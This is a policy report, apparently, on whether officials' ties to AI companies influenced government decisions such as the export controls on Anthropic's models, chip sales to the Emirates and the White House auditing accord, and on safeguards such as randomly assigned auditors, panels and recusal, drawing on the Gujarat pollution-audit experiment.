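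Even if someone with ties to a company influenced a decision, that would not prove favouritism, because they may have given honest advice that happened to suit the company. Ties can also hurt applicants, as they seem to have hurt Democratic donors who applied for tariff exclusions.

| Decision | Alleged tie | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Export controls on Anthropic's models | Officials' hostility to the company | Opportunity shown |
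| Limited release of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 | Donations and access to the president | Opportunity shown, but the decision went against the company |
| Advanced chips for the United Arab Emirates | Emirati stake in a Trump family company | Opportunity shown |
| Suspended inquiry into a large Nvidia customer | Nvidia shares held by the commerce secretary's family firm | Opportunity shown |
| AI order cancelled in May 2026 | David Sacks's technology investments | Influence shown, motive unknown |
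| Stalled plan for an industry-funded regulator | Executives' donations and access to the president | Opportunity shown |
| France's position on the EU's AI Act | Former minister's shares in Mistral | Opportunity shown |
| South Korea's choice of national AI developers | Officials' former jobs at Naver and LG | Opportunity shown, but Naver lost |
| Permit for xAI's turbines in Memphis | Local jobs and tax revenue | Tie shown |
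| Approval of AI services in Chinese provinces | Officials' stake in local companies | None possible from the public lists |

### The controls on Anthropic's models

Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public on 9 June 2026. It gave Mythos 5, the model underlying Fable, only to a small group of organisations that protect critical computer systems, because it is so good at finding and exploiting software flaws. On 12 June the Commerce Department barred the company from giving any foreign national access to either model without a licence. Anthropic could not check its users' nationality, so it took both models offline for everyone.

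Anthropic had been quarrelling with the administration for months. In October 2025 Sacks accused it of using fear of AI to shape regulation in its favour. In February 2026 it refused to let the Pentagon use its models for mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons, and the Pentagon labelled it a "supply-chain risk". Anthropic also employs several former Biden officials, according to The Washington Post's *How Anthropic lost the White House's trust*.

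A warning from Amazon was the immediate cause of the controls. Its researchers had found a "jailbreak", a way around Fable's safeguards. Herrera and Nolan (2026), in *The week that changed AI*, reported that Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned it on 11 June during a call with White House officials about something else. The officials encouraged him to tell Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, which he did the same day. Jassy added that he was also worried about other labs' models.

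Amazon had invested at least $13 billion in Anthropic, so the warning put its own investment at risk. Reuters' *Amazon voiced concerns about Anthropic AI models before US government's crackdown* describes Jassy as one of several technology leaders who had raised concerns that week. Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models* reports that five other companies testing Fable also found a workaround. This makes it unlikely that one company used its connections to harm a competitor.

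Officials blamed Anthropic's response. One told Fox Business that the company had shown "recklessness". Sacks said the administration had asked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to fix the problem or withdraw the model, and that Amodei had refused. Sacks also denied any connection with the Pentagon dispute, as Nolan (2026) reported in *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down* Mythos.

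People close to Anthropic said that the company had never refused to fix anything and that the government's first call gave it 90 minutes to take the models down, with no details of the threat. Anthropic wrote in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that the technique had uncovered only minor flaws, which other public models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could also find. Bloomberg's *Howard Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* reported that the Commerce Secretary's letter cited his legal powers but gave no basis for the restrictions. Without written reasons from that day, outsiders can't tell whether the later explanations match the original reasons.

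Some of the security concerns predated Amazon's warning. Two White House officials told The Washington Post that the administration had approved Anthropic's list of 111 organisations that would get Mythos, and that Anthropic later disclosed that about 50 more already had access. One was a South Korean telecommunications company that officials suspected of links to China. The Defense Department, the CIA and the National Security Agency (NSA) wanted export controls, but others in the administration urged caution. *White House’s export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access* (Albergotti, 2026) cited a source who said officials also suspected that a China-linked group had used the model.

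These are ordinary reasons for an export control, but the accounts come from anonymous officials defending a decision already made. A person close to Anthropic disputed parts of them, telling The Washington Post that the company had quickly cut off the South Korean firm and that officials first threatened export controls on 12 June.

Officials' remarks are the best evidence that hostility played a part. "They screwed us," one said in Axios' *They screwed us* (2026). According to the same article, the administration was also annoyed that Anthropic had enlisted a security expert whom it saw as a "radical Democrat". That happened after the models went offline, so it can't have caused the order, but it shows that some officials saw the dispute in partisan terms.

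On 27 August a federal judge in California ruled on part of the earlier quarrel, striking down one of the Pentagon's two supply-chain designations because it violated Anthropic's First and Fifth Amendment rights to free speech and due process. In September an appeals court upheld the other designation, which rests on a different law, according to Harris and Cho in *US Federal Government And Anthropic*. The August ruling is the closest thing to an official finding that hostility changed an AI decision, but it concerns a Pentagon decision about its suppliers. The Commerce Department imposed the export controls, and an official told The Washington Post that Lutnick was presenting himself as Anthropic's friend.

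The controls ended on 30 June, after Anthropic added a safeguard against the reported jailbreak. Thomas, Freifeld and Seetharaman saw a letter in which Lutnick reserved the right to reimpose the controls if circumstances changed or Anthropic broke its commitments.

### OpenAI's restrictions two weeks later

OpenAI is the obvious comparison with Anthropic. Its president, Greg Brockman, and his wife Anna have given $25 million to Trump and organisations affiliated with him, and its chief executive, Sam Altman, has attended fund-raisers with Trump. If political support protected developers from restrictions, it should have protected OpenAI.

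But in late June two White House offices asked OpenAI to limit the release of GPT-5.6. A source in Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) said the reason was the model's "Mythos-like" capability. OpenAI first released the model to about 20 companies that the government had approved, according to Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026). It released the model to the public on 9 July, after further government testing, according to Engadget's *OpenAI gets permission to roll out GPT-5.6 to the public*.

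| | Anthropic's Fable 5 | OpenAI's GPT-5.6 |
|---|---|---|
| When the government intervened | Three days after public release | Before release |
| Form of the intervention | Licence requirement, with criminal and civil penalties | Request |
| Warning | 90 minutes, by Anthropic's account | About a month of previews and meetings |
| Delay to full public access | 19 days offline | 13 days of limited access |

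The delays were fairly similar, which suggests that officials cared mostly about what the models could do. When the government imposed the controls on Anthropic, an official said that any future model as capable as Mythos would have to go through the government before release. GPT-5.6 was an early test of that rule, and officials applied the rule even though the model's developer had much better political connections than Anthropic.

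Officials handled the two interventions very differently, though, making a request of OpenAI but giving Anthropic an ultimatum. They may have been harsher with Anthropic because they disliked the company, or because Fable was already in public use and GPT-5.6 was not. OpenAI had also seen what happened to Anthropic, which gave it a strong reason to cooperate. And once people had accused the administration of singling out Anthropic, restricting OpenAI, its main competitor, was a good way to answer them.

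Anthropic says that the government explicitly approved Fable's release. A written approval from before 9 June, if one exists, could settle much of this question. It would make it hard to argue that OpenAI got gentler treatment because it had consulted the government and Anthropic had not. An investigator would also want the security agencies' first proposals for controls, with their dates, and test results showing whether officials held both models to the same standard on jailbreaks.

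The evidence on the Anthropic controls shows only that a conflict of interest could have influenced the decision. The Defense Department pressed for the controls while it was in a legal battle with Anthropic. But the CIA and the NSA also wanted them, and there is no good evidence that a company on better terms with the administration would have kept a similar model online.

The case could still affect later decisions. The Next Web's *Silicon Valley backed Trump to kill AI regulation* (2026) cites a Politico report that AI companies are afraid to press the White House for clearer rules in case it retaliates with export controls. Companies that fear retaliation are also unlikely to complain about favouritism.

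### Chips for the Emirates

Trump's family has business interests in AI and has taken money from a government that wanted American AI chips. *Trump's AI-related Investments Pose Possible Conflicts* (Goddard, 2026) quotes a Washington Post report that the family's businesses are increasingly intertwined with the AI boom. Unlike his recent predecessors, Trump has not put his assets in a blind trust, and he has continued to trade shares in office.

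The most serious allegation concerns World Liberty Financial, a cryptocurrency company that Trump's family owns jointly with the family of Steve Witkoff, his Middle East envoy. Four days before the inauguration in January 2025, a firm associated with Sheikh Tahnoon bin Zayed Al Nahyan bought 49 percent of the company for $500 million. Tahnoon is the Emirati president's brother and runs a very large state investment fund. ABC News' *White House faces questions over UAE royal’s investment*, which draws on a Wall Street Journal investigation, reports that he agreed to pay half up front, of which as much as $187 million would have gone to the Trump family.

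In May 2025 MGX, an Emirati investment firm that Tahnoon chairs, announced that it would use World Liberty's digital token to invest $2 billion in the crypto exchange Binance. Shortly afterwards the Trump administration agreed to supply the Emirates with advanced chips. The Biden administration had declined to do so because it feared the chips would end up in China.

World Liberty's spokesman said neither Trump nor Witkoff was involved in selling the stake, and that any link to the chip decision was "100% false". The White House said Trump had no conflict of interest because his children manage his assets in a trust. This is a weak defence, because a blind trust normally has an independent trustee who keeps the owner from knowing what it holds. Trump could also benefit from the sale without having negotiated it. The conflict-of-interest statute does not apply to him.

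Trump might have approved the chips anyway. His administration favoured selling American AI technology abroad, and Sacks, who negotiated the Emirati deal, had argued for looser limits on chip exports in general. In November 2025 the Commerce Department authorised sales of up to 35,000 of Nvidia's best chips to G42, an Emirati company that Tahnoon also chairs, and the same number to Humain, a Saudi state company. This equal treatment counts against the idea that the Emirates had bought a special favour. But the comparison is only partial, because Saudi Arabia has ties to Trump too: the Trump Organization has licensing deals with a Saudi-owned property developer.

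Robert Weissman, co-president of the campaign group Public Citizen, told ABC News that Trump might have made the same decision without the money, "but we've got no way to know that". The evidence shows a very large financial tie and a president with the power to act on it, but not whether the tie influenced his decision. To establish that, an investigator would need to know when Trump and Witkoff learned who had bought the stake, what advice was given by officials who opposed the chip deal, and whether drafts of the deal became more generous after the payments.

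### Nvidia and the Megaspeed inquiry

Megaspeed, a Singapore company, has bought more than $4.8 billion of Nvidia's advanced chips since June 2024, according to the Senate Banking Committee (2026). US authorities suspected it of helping Chinese customers get restricted chips. The Commerce Department opened an investigation and then suspended it in 2025. In November 2026 several members of Congress asked why, after reports that US officials suspected a former Megaspeed executive of spying for China. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, acknowledged a close personal relationship with that executive and resigned. Megaspeed says its business is lawful, and nobody has found that it broke the rules.

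The official with the alleged tie is Lutnick, who used to lead the financial firm Cantor Fitzgerald, which his sons now run. Yeni Şafak's *US senator demands 'immediate action' on China AI chip loopholes* reports that Senator Maria Cantwell asked whether the firm's stake in Nvidia, reportedly worth $1.2 billion when Trump nominated Lutnick, had compromised enforcement. His sons are adults, so the conflict-of-interest statute does not count their interests as his. A broker may also hold shares to hedge its clients' trades, so the family might gain much less from a rise in Nvidia's price than the stake implies.

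Cantwell's letter cites reports that the suspension followed contact between Nvidia's general counsel and the investigators, apparently with permission from Jeffrey Kessler, the under secretary in charge of export controls. It also gives a more innocent explanation, that the Justice Department had asked for the case for a criminal investigation. Regulators often pause their own inquiries when prosecutors take over. But the Commerce Department imposed no interim ban on exports to Megaspeed. Bessent said that the Treasury, the Pentagon, the State Department and the US Trade Representative's office had for months favoured putting the company on a trade blacklist. Reuters' *Maria Cantwell accuses Lutnick of delaying action on China’s access* reports his remark that only Commerce, which controls the list, was against it.

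Megaspeed may have benefited from a general policy. The Commerce Department had added no companies to the blacklist since October 2025, the longest gap in more than a decade, and had held back from adding more than 100 Chinese companies that officials had flagged as security risks. The Straits Times' *Trump’s commerce chief Lutnick criticised over chip exports after Nvidia CEO resignation* reports that the reason was a fear of worsening relations with China. If Commerce was lenient with everyone, we can infer little about the role of Lutnick's family from its leniency towards an Nvidia customer.

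The inquiries also cover Trump's decision in December 2025 to let Nvidia sell its H200 chips to China. The chips had to pass through the United States, where the government collected a 25 percent tariff. In a letter published by the Senate Finance Committee (2026), the top Democrats on two congressional committees called the tariff an unconstitutional export tax. They also wrote that some of the approved buyers had no physical presence at their listed addresses. Cantwell argued that the tariff gave the government a "perverse financial incentive" to approve exports. The tariff may be bad policy, but it is not a conflict of interest in the usual sense, because the money goes to the Treasury, not an official.

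In the suspended inquiry, the evidence shows an opportunity for influence, because Lutnick's department made the decision and Nvidia's lawyer had access to the people handling the case. The order of events matters most, because the innocent explanation is much stronger if the Justice Department asked for the case before Nvidia's lawyer contacted the investigators. The legislators have told the administration to preserve the licence files and its communications with Nvidia. These records should contain the dates, and would also show whether Lutnick took part personally.

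### The AI order cancelled in May

The best evidence that someone with a tie changed an AI decision comes from the executive order on frontier models. Trump planned to sign an earlier version in May 2026. The White House invited technology executives to the ceremony but cancelled it hours before the start. Lawfare, a publication on national security law, reports that calls from Sacks and other technology leaders led to the cancellation.

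Hindustan Times' *Inside the White House Tussle to Sway Trump on AI*, a reprint of a Wall Street Journal article, reports that Susie Wiles, then the White House chief of staff, told others that Sacks had persuaded Trump in a last-minute call. She and Bessent had not expected it and were unhappy, because a White House team had spent months negotiating the order. Twelve days later, at their urging, Trump signed a weaker version that gave the government 30 days, rather than 90, to examine a model before its release to trusted partners.

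The calls influenced the decision. The ceremony was only hours away, and it is fairly clear that it would have gone ahead without them. Sacks was not the only caller, so he may not be solely responsible, but the White House chief of staff was well placed to know whose call had mattered. The final order, however, shows that officials on the other side had influence too.

Sacks's motive is much less clear. The main public objection to the draft was that it would slow American developers in their race with China, and he had opposed AI regulation throughout his time in government. He might have made the same decision if he had owned no shares. His venture firm still had stakes in many AI start-ups, under the waivers he had received as AI czar, and in Elon Musk's SpaceX, which competes with Anthropic and OpenAI. SpaceX would benefit directly from a shorter review. Most of the start-ups do not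 build frontier models, so a review of 30 days rather than 90 would affect them only indirectly, for example by letting them use new models sooner.

Some administration officials had the same suspicion and privately researched Sacks's businesses to see whether he could profit from blocking regulation, but the Journal did not report what they found. A list of his and his firm's holdings on the day of the call and his earlier comments on drafts of the order would help. If he had made the same objections before he acquired the relevant investments, or after he sold them, his views would be the more likely explanation.

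Later in the year, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Huang of Nvidia and Musk each spoke directly and separately to Trump about another proposal, an industry-funded regulator modelled on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority, which oversees American brokerage firms. Demis Hassabis of Google had suggested it, and many executives liked the idea. These three did not, because they worried about who would sit on the new body and whether it would concentrate power in OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. Trump did not go ahead with it.

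According to the Journal's sources, the executives had stalled the plan. But this time there was no ceremony to cancel, and Trump had resisted regulation all year, so he might have refused anyway. Donations don't explain the outcome well either. Huang had given money for Trump's new White House ballroom and Meta had made a similar pledge, but the Brockmans had given $25 million, and OpenAI was one of the companies that the opponents thought the plan would strengthen. The verdict is therefore "opportunity shown", since the executives clearly had access to Trump that a smaller company would not have had.

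### Mistral and the French government

Place-based ties are easier to find outside Washington, because governments elsewhere often support local AI companies openly. In November 2023, late in the negotiations over the EU's AI Act, France, Germany and Italy opposed binding rules for the general-purpose models on which other AI products depend, and wanted codes of conduct instead. This suited Mistral, a Paris start-up founded earlier that year.

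Cédric O, France's digital minister until 2022, later advised the AI company Mistral and owned shares in it. He campaigned publicly against strict rules for models like Mistral's. He also sat on a committee that advised the French government on generative AI, which gave him a way to reach ministers.

The French government argued that Europe should regulate uses of AI rather than the technology itself, and should not hold back its own developers. This policy openly favoured a home company, and a government without a former minister at Mistral might have adopted it too. Germany also had a local developer to protect, Aleph Alpha, but Italy took the same position without a company of similar importance.

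Mistral got only part of what it wanted. The Act imposes binding duties on all general-purpose models and stricter ones on those with systemic risk, though it relaxes some duties for open models without systemic risk. The evidence shows that O had an opportunity to influence the French position, but not that he did. Drafts of that position from before and after his contacts with ministers could show whether he changed it or only agreed with it.

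### South Korea's national developers

South Korea's case is closer to an ordinary licensing decision because officials chose between named applicants. In August 2025 the science ministry selected five teams to build national AI models with government support, including teams from Naver, the country's largest internet company, and LG, an electronics group. The science minister, Bae Kyung-hoon, had run LG's AI research institute, and the president's senior secretary for AI, Ha Jung-woo, had run Naver's AI research.

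Both men had recently worked for applicants, and Bae's ministry made the selection, so there was an opportunity for their ties to influence it. It is also plausible that the ties mattered because of what the men knew, since few people in the country knew the technology better, and Naver and LG were strong candidates on any reasonable criteria.

In its next decision, in January 2026, the ministry cut the group to three teams. LG stayed in with high scores, but Naver lost its place because its model reused components from a Chinese one, which broke the requirement to build an original model. Ha's former job did not keep Naver in, but this does not show whether Bae's former job helped LG. The individual scores could help to answer that, especially if reviewers did not know which company had built each model. It would also help to know whether Bae withdrew from decisions on LG.

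### Turbines in Memphis

Musk's company xAI built a large data centre in Memphis, Tennessee, in 2024 and powered it partly with gas turbines, which it at first ran without air-pollution permits. The county health department accepted that turbines on a site for less than a year did not need permits. In July 2025 the department issued a permit for 15 turbines, over objections from residents and environmental groups worried about the air in nearby neighbourhoods.

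The city's mayor and its chamber of commerce had supported the project, which promised jobs and substantial tax revenue. This kind of place-based tie comes with the job, as it did for the state bank examiners. The harm was local, as in the studies of Chinese mayors and factory pollution, but so were the benefits. The people nearest the turbines did not necessarily gain from the tax revenue.

The evidence shows that the tie existed but not that it influenced the health department, whose staff may have believed they were applying the rules correctly. The best check would be how the department treated other companies. If it let a hospital or factory with no comparable investment run temporary turbines on the same terms, the decision would look like an ordinary reading of the rules, but if it required a permit, the decision would look more like favouritism.

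### Provincial approvals in China

China should eventually offer the best data on place-based ties. To offer generative AI to the Chinese public, companies must normally register it with the internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration of China. The regulator's provincial office reviews each application before passing it to the national office. Provinces compete to attract AI companies, so provincial reviewers may want local applicants to succeed.

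The regulator publishes lists of approved services with each company's name, its province and the date. Beijing, Shanghai and Guangdong have many more approvals than other provinces, but most of China's AI companies are there, so this is no sign of favouritism. The lists leave out refusals and waiting times. With those, a researcher could test for bias by looking at reviews in which the official changed partway through, as the study of Chinese share listings did.

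## Which safeguards limit the influence of ties, and what do they cost?

A government can take precautions against favouritism without proving that it has happened. Some precautions keep a person with a tie away from the case, while others let that person work on it but have someone else check the result. Only one package of safeguards discussed here has been tested in a large randomised experiment, with pollution auditors in India. For most of the others, the evidence is indirect and comes from studies of favouritism.

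### Selling, stepping aside and moving people around

Divestment removes a financial interest completely, so nobody has to judge whether it is too small to matter. It does nothing about friendships, home towns or the hope of a future job. The cost falls mainly on the official, who may have to sell early and pay tax on the gain. Congress could make divestment easier for temporary experts by letting them postpone that tax, as permanent officials often can.

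Recusal works for any declared tie. It causes little disruption if a colleague can take the case, but a great deal if the tie covers most of the official's job. Recusal may change little on a large committee, as Lurie and colleagues found with drug advisers, and matters more when one official decides alone.

A ban on home postings does not rely on officials to disclose their ties honestly. Imperial China kept magistrates out of their home provinces for centuries. Such a ban would have prevented Chinese auditors from being lenient towards their home towns, but it would also have excluded the local-born mayors who reduced pollution. The auditors' leniency did not extend to the rest of their home province, so a ban could be narrow. An agency might keep officials off applications from their own metropolitan area and let them handle those from the rest of the state. Even a narrow ban would be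 awkward for frontier AI, because so many developers and specialists are in the San Francisco Bay Area.

Rotation replaces people before they get too close to a company, but their replacements may have the same incentives. In the Indian state of Gujarat, a firm could audit the same plant for at most three years in a row. *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) found that false reports were common anyway. Alternating state and federal bank examiners was more effective, probably because they worked for different governments. Each rotation also loses some expertise, which is a serious problem in a field with few experts.

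### The Gujarat experiment

Gujarat's pollution control board regulates about 20,000 industrial plants. Since 1996, those with high potential to pollute have had to submit a yearly audit. An audit team visits for about a day in each of three seasons, measures pollutants in the wastewater and chimney gases, and reports to the plant and the board. Under the original system, the plant chose and paid the audit firm. The board could revoke a firm's certificate for false reports, but it considered the reports so unreliable that it barely reviewed them.

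The prices also made it evident that some auditors were skipping measurements. Doing the work properly at a textile plant, the most common type in the study, cost roughly 40,000 rupees. Plants paid around 24,000 on average, and auditors and plants said that a report could cost as little as 10,000, or about $200.

Duflo and colleagues worked with the board on an experiment that covered all 473 eligible plants in the regions of Ahmedabad and Surat. They randomly chose 233 of these for a new system, which ran for two years from 2009 and changed four things:

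- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random.
- A central pool paid the auditor a fixed 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the work and a small profit.
- Staff from engineering colleges made unannounced visits to repeat 20 percent of the readings, typically about ten days after the audit.
- In the second year, auditors' pay depended on their accuracy.

For each pollutant, the researchers measured accuracy as

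gap = (auditor's reading − repeat reading) / standard deviation of repeat readings

and then averaged the gaps, giving air and water equal weight. A negative score meant that the auditor had reported too little pollution. The most accurate half of the auditors earned 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the worst quarter 35,000, which kept the average at 45,000.

Under the old system, auditors falsely reported 29 percent of readings as within the legal limit. Many of the false figures were just below the limit, presumably because much lower ones would have attracted more attention. The new system reduced false reports of compliance by 23 percentage points, or about 80 percent. Pollution also fell, by 0.21 of a standard deviation. The dirtiest plants, which the board punished most severely, made the largest cuts.

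In the second year, 15 of the 34 audit firms worked under both systems at once. These firms reported more truthfully under the new system, so the improvement came from the system and did not depend on finding more honest auditors.

The experiment tested the four changes as a package, so it cannot show how much each contributed. Duflo and colleagues argue that each change depends on the others. A well-paid auditor whom nobody checks can still take a bribe. An auditor whom the plant chooses profits from a reputation for leniency, even with some checks. And random assignment achieves little if the fee doesn't cover the cost of the measurements.

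The new fee was nearly twice the old average, and the repeat visits cost extra. The reform did not change the share of plants that submitted no report, which was about 30 percent in both groups. The results might also differ in an industry where the regulator cannot punish the violations an honest auditor finds.

### Outside auditors for six AI companies

On 29 September 2026, six American AI companies (Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI, Anthropic and SpaceX) agreed to an arrangement that looks much like Gujarat's old one. They signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which uses the administration's preferred name for AI. According to the law firm Crowell & Moring's summary, *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026), the one-page document commits each company to internal controls on its models, an internal team to check them, an independent outside auditor or evaluator,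 and oversight by a board committee.

The companies met administration officials on 3 December and agreed to hire the auditors by the end of the month. They also aim to have an independent board committee review their compliance by 31 January, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). The pledges are voluntary, and Stan (2026) pointed out in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* that the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work.

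Under the accord, each company selects its own auditor. The accord does not establish a common, government-appointed auditor or a single testing method, according to Business Standard's *US AI accord*. Desai (2026) complained in *Schellman CEO* that it also does not define who qualifies as an auditor, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest. Desai's company sells such assessments and would gain from stricter standards, but the accord is only one page long, which leaves little room for definitions.

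OpenAI has gone furthest in public. On 16 November it announced agreements with four outside research groups, METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire, and said their work would support its commitments under the accord, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. In many cases OpenAI approves the members of the assessors' teams and chooses which staff they may speak to, according to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026). The magazine's parent company is suing OpenAI, but NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) also described the programme as much more restrictive than the "employee level" access Sam Altman had promised.

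The terms offer some protection. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that OpenAI can redact Apollo's findings, but not simply because they are unfavourable. The protocols listed in OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* also include conflict disclosures, cooling-off periods and a way to settle disputes. Mowshowitz thought the four groups credible and welcomed the programme, but found that the programme fell short of Altman's pledge.

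METR takes no money for its risk assessments, according to its *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control*, but AI companies give it access to models and free use of them. METR therefore still depends on these companies, because one that disliked a report could withhold access next time.

The auditors' reports go to a committee of the company's own board. The administration has a task force for AI policy, but El Cronista's *What is Trump's 'Super Intelligence Force'?* found in early October that nothing released by then gave the task force a role in enforcing the accord.

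| | Gujarat before | Gujarat experiment | White House accord |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who selects the auditor | The plant | Researchers, at random | The company |
| Who pays | The plant | Central pool, at a fixed rate | The company, unless the auditor declines payment |
| Who checks the auditor | The regulator, rarely | Engineering colleges, on 20 percent of readings | The company's board committee |

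The government could copy the experiment by having the six companies pay into a common fund and drawing auditors at random from an approved list. The checks would be harder to copy because anyone with the right equipment can measure a chimney's emissions again, while no standard instrument shows whether a model would deceive its developer. A second team could still repeat a sample of the tests on the same version of the model.

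The regulator would have to repeat more than a fifth of the AI audits. If each visit had a 20 percent chance of being checked, an auditor who falsified readings on ten visits would have an 89 percent chance (1 − 0.8^10) of facing at least one check. An AI auditor with one client and one report a year would face only a 20 percent chance. With six companies, checking every audit would be reasonable.

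Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, propose several of the missing safeguards, including disclosure of auditors' financial relationships, standard contracts that stop companies from shopping for a lenient auditor, and cooling-off periods for people who move between auditing and industry. They also call for urgent work on other ways to pay auditors, and for an "auditor of auditors" that could revoke accreditation, like the body that has overseen American company auditors since 2002. Several of the co-authors work at METR, Apollo and Transluce, so they are partly proposing rules for themselves.

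An official with no ties may still rely on an audit report, and if the applicant chose and paid the auditor, that relationship can influence the licensing decision just as the official's own ties might.

### Panels, second reviews and inspectors

Random assignment stops a company from steering its application to a friendly official, but that official may still get it by chance. If two of an agency's 12 reviewers have an undeclared tie to the applicant, a single randomly chosen reviewer has a 17 percent chance of being one of them. A random panel of three has a 45 percent chance of including at least one of them, but only about a 5 percent chance of including both, which would give them a majority. A panel therefore makes it more likely that someone with a tie takes part but less likely that ties decide the result, provided the other members don't defer to a colleague. A panel of three also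 requires three times as many reviewers per application.

Review by a second body is one of the best-supported safeguards. Outside supervision nearly halved the leniency that Chinese auditors showed towards their home towns. The second body must not share the tie, as the case of the Sichuan earthquake showed. The main drawback is delay. Several departments already review US chip licences, and many exporters wait for months, so a further review of every case would be hard to justify. A second body could instead review a random sample of cases and every case in which the final decision departed from staff advice.

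An inspector general can read files and interview staff, but usually reviews decisions only after they are made. The steel tariff programme had an inspector general and showed no link between donations and approvals, though the inspector general may not have been the reason. Close inspection can also make officials too cautious. For example, Chinese cities may have cancelled some deserving subsidies when anti-corruption inspectors arrived. In the United States, inspectors general also have limited job security, and President Trump dismissed more than a dozen in January 2025.

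### Criteria, expiry dates and courts

Precise criteria limit what a tie can influence, as the "Made in China 2025" list did in the China tariff exclusions. But a precise rule can be wrong for an unusual case, and companies can write their applications to fit it. Published reasons help mainly when someone with power reads them, and they must be specific enough to compare with the file.

An expiry date limits the damage from a bad exemption and lets different officials review it. But yearly renewal also gives officials a recurring favour to grant and companies a reason to keep donating. Nobody seems to have measured which effect is larger. The case for expiry is strongest when a government acts in a hurry. For example, an emergency restriction on a model could lapse after two weeks unless a panel with no ties to the developer or its competitors confirmed it in writing.

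Courts are independent of the agency and can force it to produce its records, but they are slow. Anthropic waited about half a year for a ruling on one of the Pentagon's designations, whereas the export controls on its models lasted less than three weeks. Judges also tend to defer to the government on national security. Much of the value of court review may come earlier, when officials write down their reasons because they expect a judge to read them.

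### When almost every expert has a tie

The most serious objection to strict rules is that few people understand frontier AI, and most of them have worked for its developers or invested in them. If an agency excludes everyone with a tie, it may have to rely on what applicants tell it. The government's AI task force itself includes Emil Michael, a Pentagon official who held xAI shares until early 2026. A ban on later industry jobs could also make officials more lenient, since lawyers at the Securities and Exchange Commission seem to have been tougher when they hoped for private work.

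Wei, Ezell and colleagues acknowledge this trade-off in *How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?* and suggest better salaries, working conditions and training for regulators, which would attract more people and give them less reason to leave. Government salaries will not match the largest pay packages in AI, but they only have to be high enough for some good people to accept.

Recusals can also be narrower. Someone who left OpenAI last year could stay out of cases about OpenAI and its direct competitors but still work on chip licences or technical standards for cyber tests. Small agencies could share a pool of experts, so that a specialist with a tie to one applicant could hand that case to a colleague and work on another agency's case instead. The pool might include university researchers, though many receive industry money too.

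An expert with a tie can also supply information without making the decision. Evidence from Chinese banking suggests that this compromise may not always be the best one. In *Subordinates in Charge*, Dessein, Gong and colleagues (2025) studied a reform that changed who decided whether to penalise banks. Before 2015, local offices of the national bank regulator gathered information about misconduct, and officials in Beijing usually made the decision. The reform let the local offices decide for local banks but not for national ones.

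A local bank branch's chance of a penalty or other formal intervention rose by 6.3 to 8.8 percentage points relative to branches of national banks, from a base of about 11 percent, despite local supervisors' reputation for leniency. The increase was larger in places further from Beijing. The average fine fell, and fines varied more.

Dessein and colleagues explain this with a model of a local supervisor who knows more than Beijing but dislikes penalties. Beijing cannot easily tell a reported moderate offence from a serious one and may overreact, so the supervisor does not report it. When given the power to decide, the supervisor imposes a small fine. If stricter supervisors or riskier banks had caused the increase in interventions, the average fine should have risen.

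The result depends on the size of the bias. The local offices still worked for Beijing, which appointed their heads and set their objectives. In the model, a supervisor with a large enough bias would do worse with more power. Most earlier studies also found central supervisors stricter than independent local ones. For AI, the result supports giving knowledgeable officials some authority over minor matters, such as small reporting failures, if a superior without ties can review their record and remove them. It only weakly supports letting an official who owns shares in an applicant decide a major licence.

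### Proposals made for AI

Wei and colleagues interviewed 17 AI policy experts in early 2024. Most did not think that industry had captured US AI policy, though many worried about its influence. In 15 of the interviews, the experts mentioned agenda-setting, or influence over which problems policymakers consider. Direct ties to officials came up less often, but one academic said that government conflict reviews were less rigorous for AI than for older industries because ethics offices don't know what jobs at AI companies involve. Training those offices would improve the reviews at little cost. Most of the experts doubted that transparency would be enough.

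Birhane, Angius and colleagues are more alarmed. In *Big AI's Regulatory Capture*, they identified 27 ways in which companies can influence regulation, including officials' ownership stakes and the revolving door, and found 249 instances of them in 100 news articles. The count reflects what journalists report and, the researchers say, does not measure how much capture occurs. Their remedies include declarations of conflicts in regulatory processes, independent audits and a clearer separation of public and private interests. They also put more faith than Wei and colleagues in campaigns, lawsuits and public pressure, because a government that benefits from companies' influence has little reason to limit it.

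The Center for American Progress focuses on decisions about individual models. It accepts that a president may need to restrict a dangerous model temporarily, but wants Congress to require disclosure, give developers access to the courts and perhaps give itself the power to override the restriction. These protections would apply whatever legal power the president used, including export controls, which the administration used against Anthropic and which are largely exempt from ordinary court review. The Center describes two recent bills, the Frontier Act and the AI Kill Switch Act, as early attempts to deal with some of these problems.

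Court review would mainly protect developers from hostile treatment. A developer would not sue over an undeserved favour, so a law against favouritism would also have to let competitors or the affected public challenge approvals. None of the three proposals includes a rule about officials' home regions.

### One request from filing to published reasons

Suppose a rule requires an outside audit of a data centre's chips before every new delivery. Alder, the company from the home town of the imaginary official Maria Keller, asks for one audit a year instead. An agency that combined the better-supported safeguards might handle the request as follows.

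On the first day, Alder files a form that names its owners, lawyers and lobbyists and explains why it wants the exemption. The agency opens an entry in its decision log. It also publishes a short notice that omits customers' names and chip quantities, and gives anyone 20 days to comment.

The next day, an ethics officer checks the reviewers' confidential declarations, which cover shareholdings, recent jobs, close friends in the industry and home regions. Keller drops out because of her home town and her former colleague at Alder. The officer draws three of the remaining reviewers at random, including one from another department. The panel may still send Keller written questions, and it asks how carefully her former colleague kept records. Her answer goes into the file with a note about both ties.

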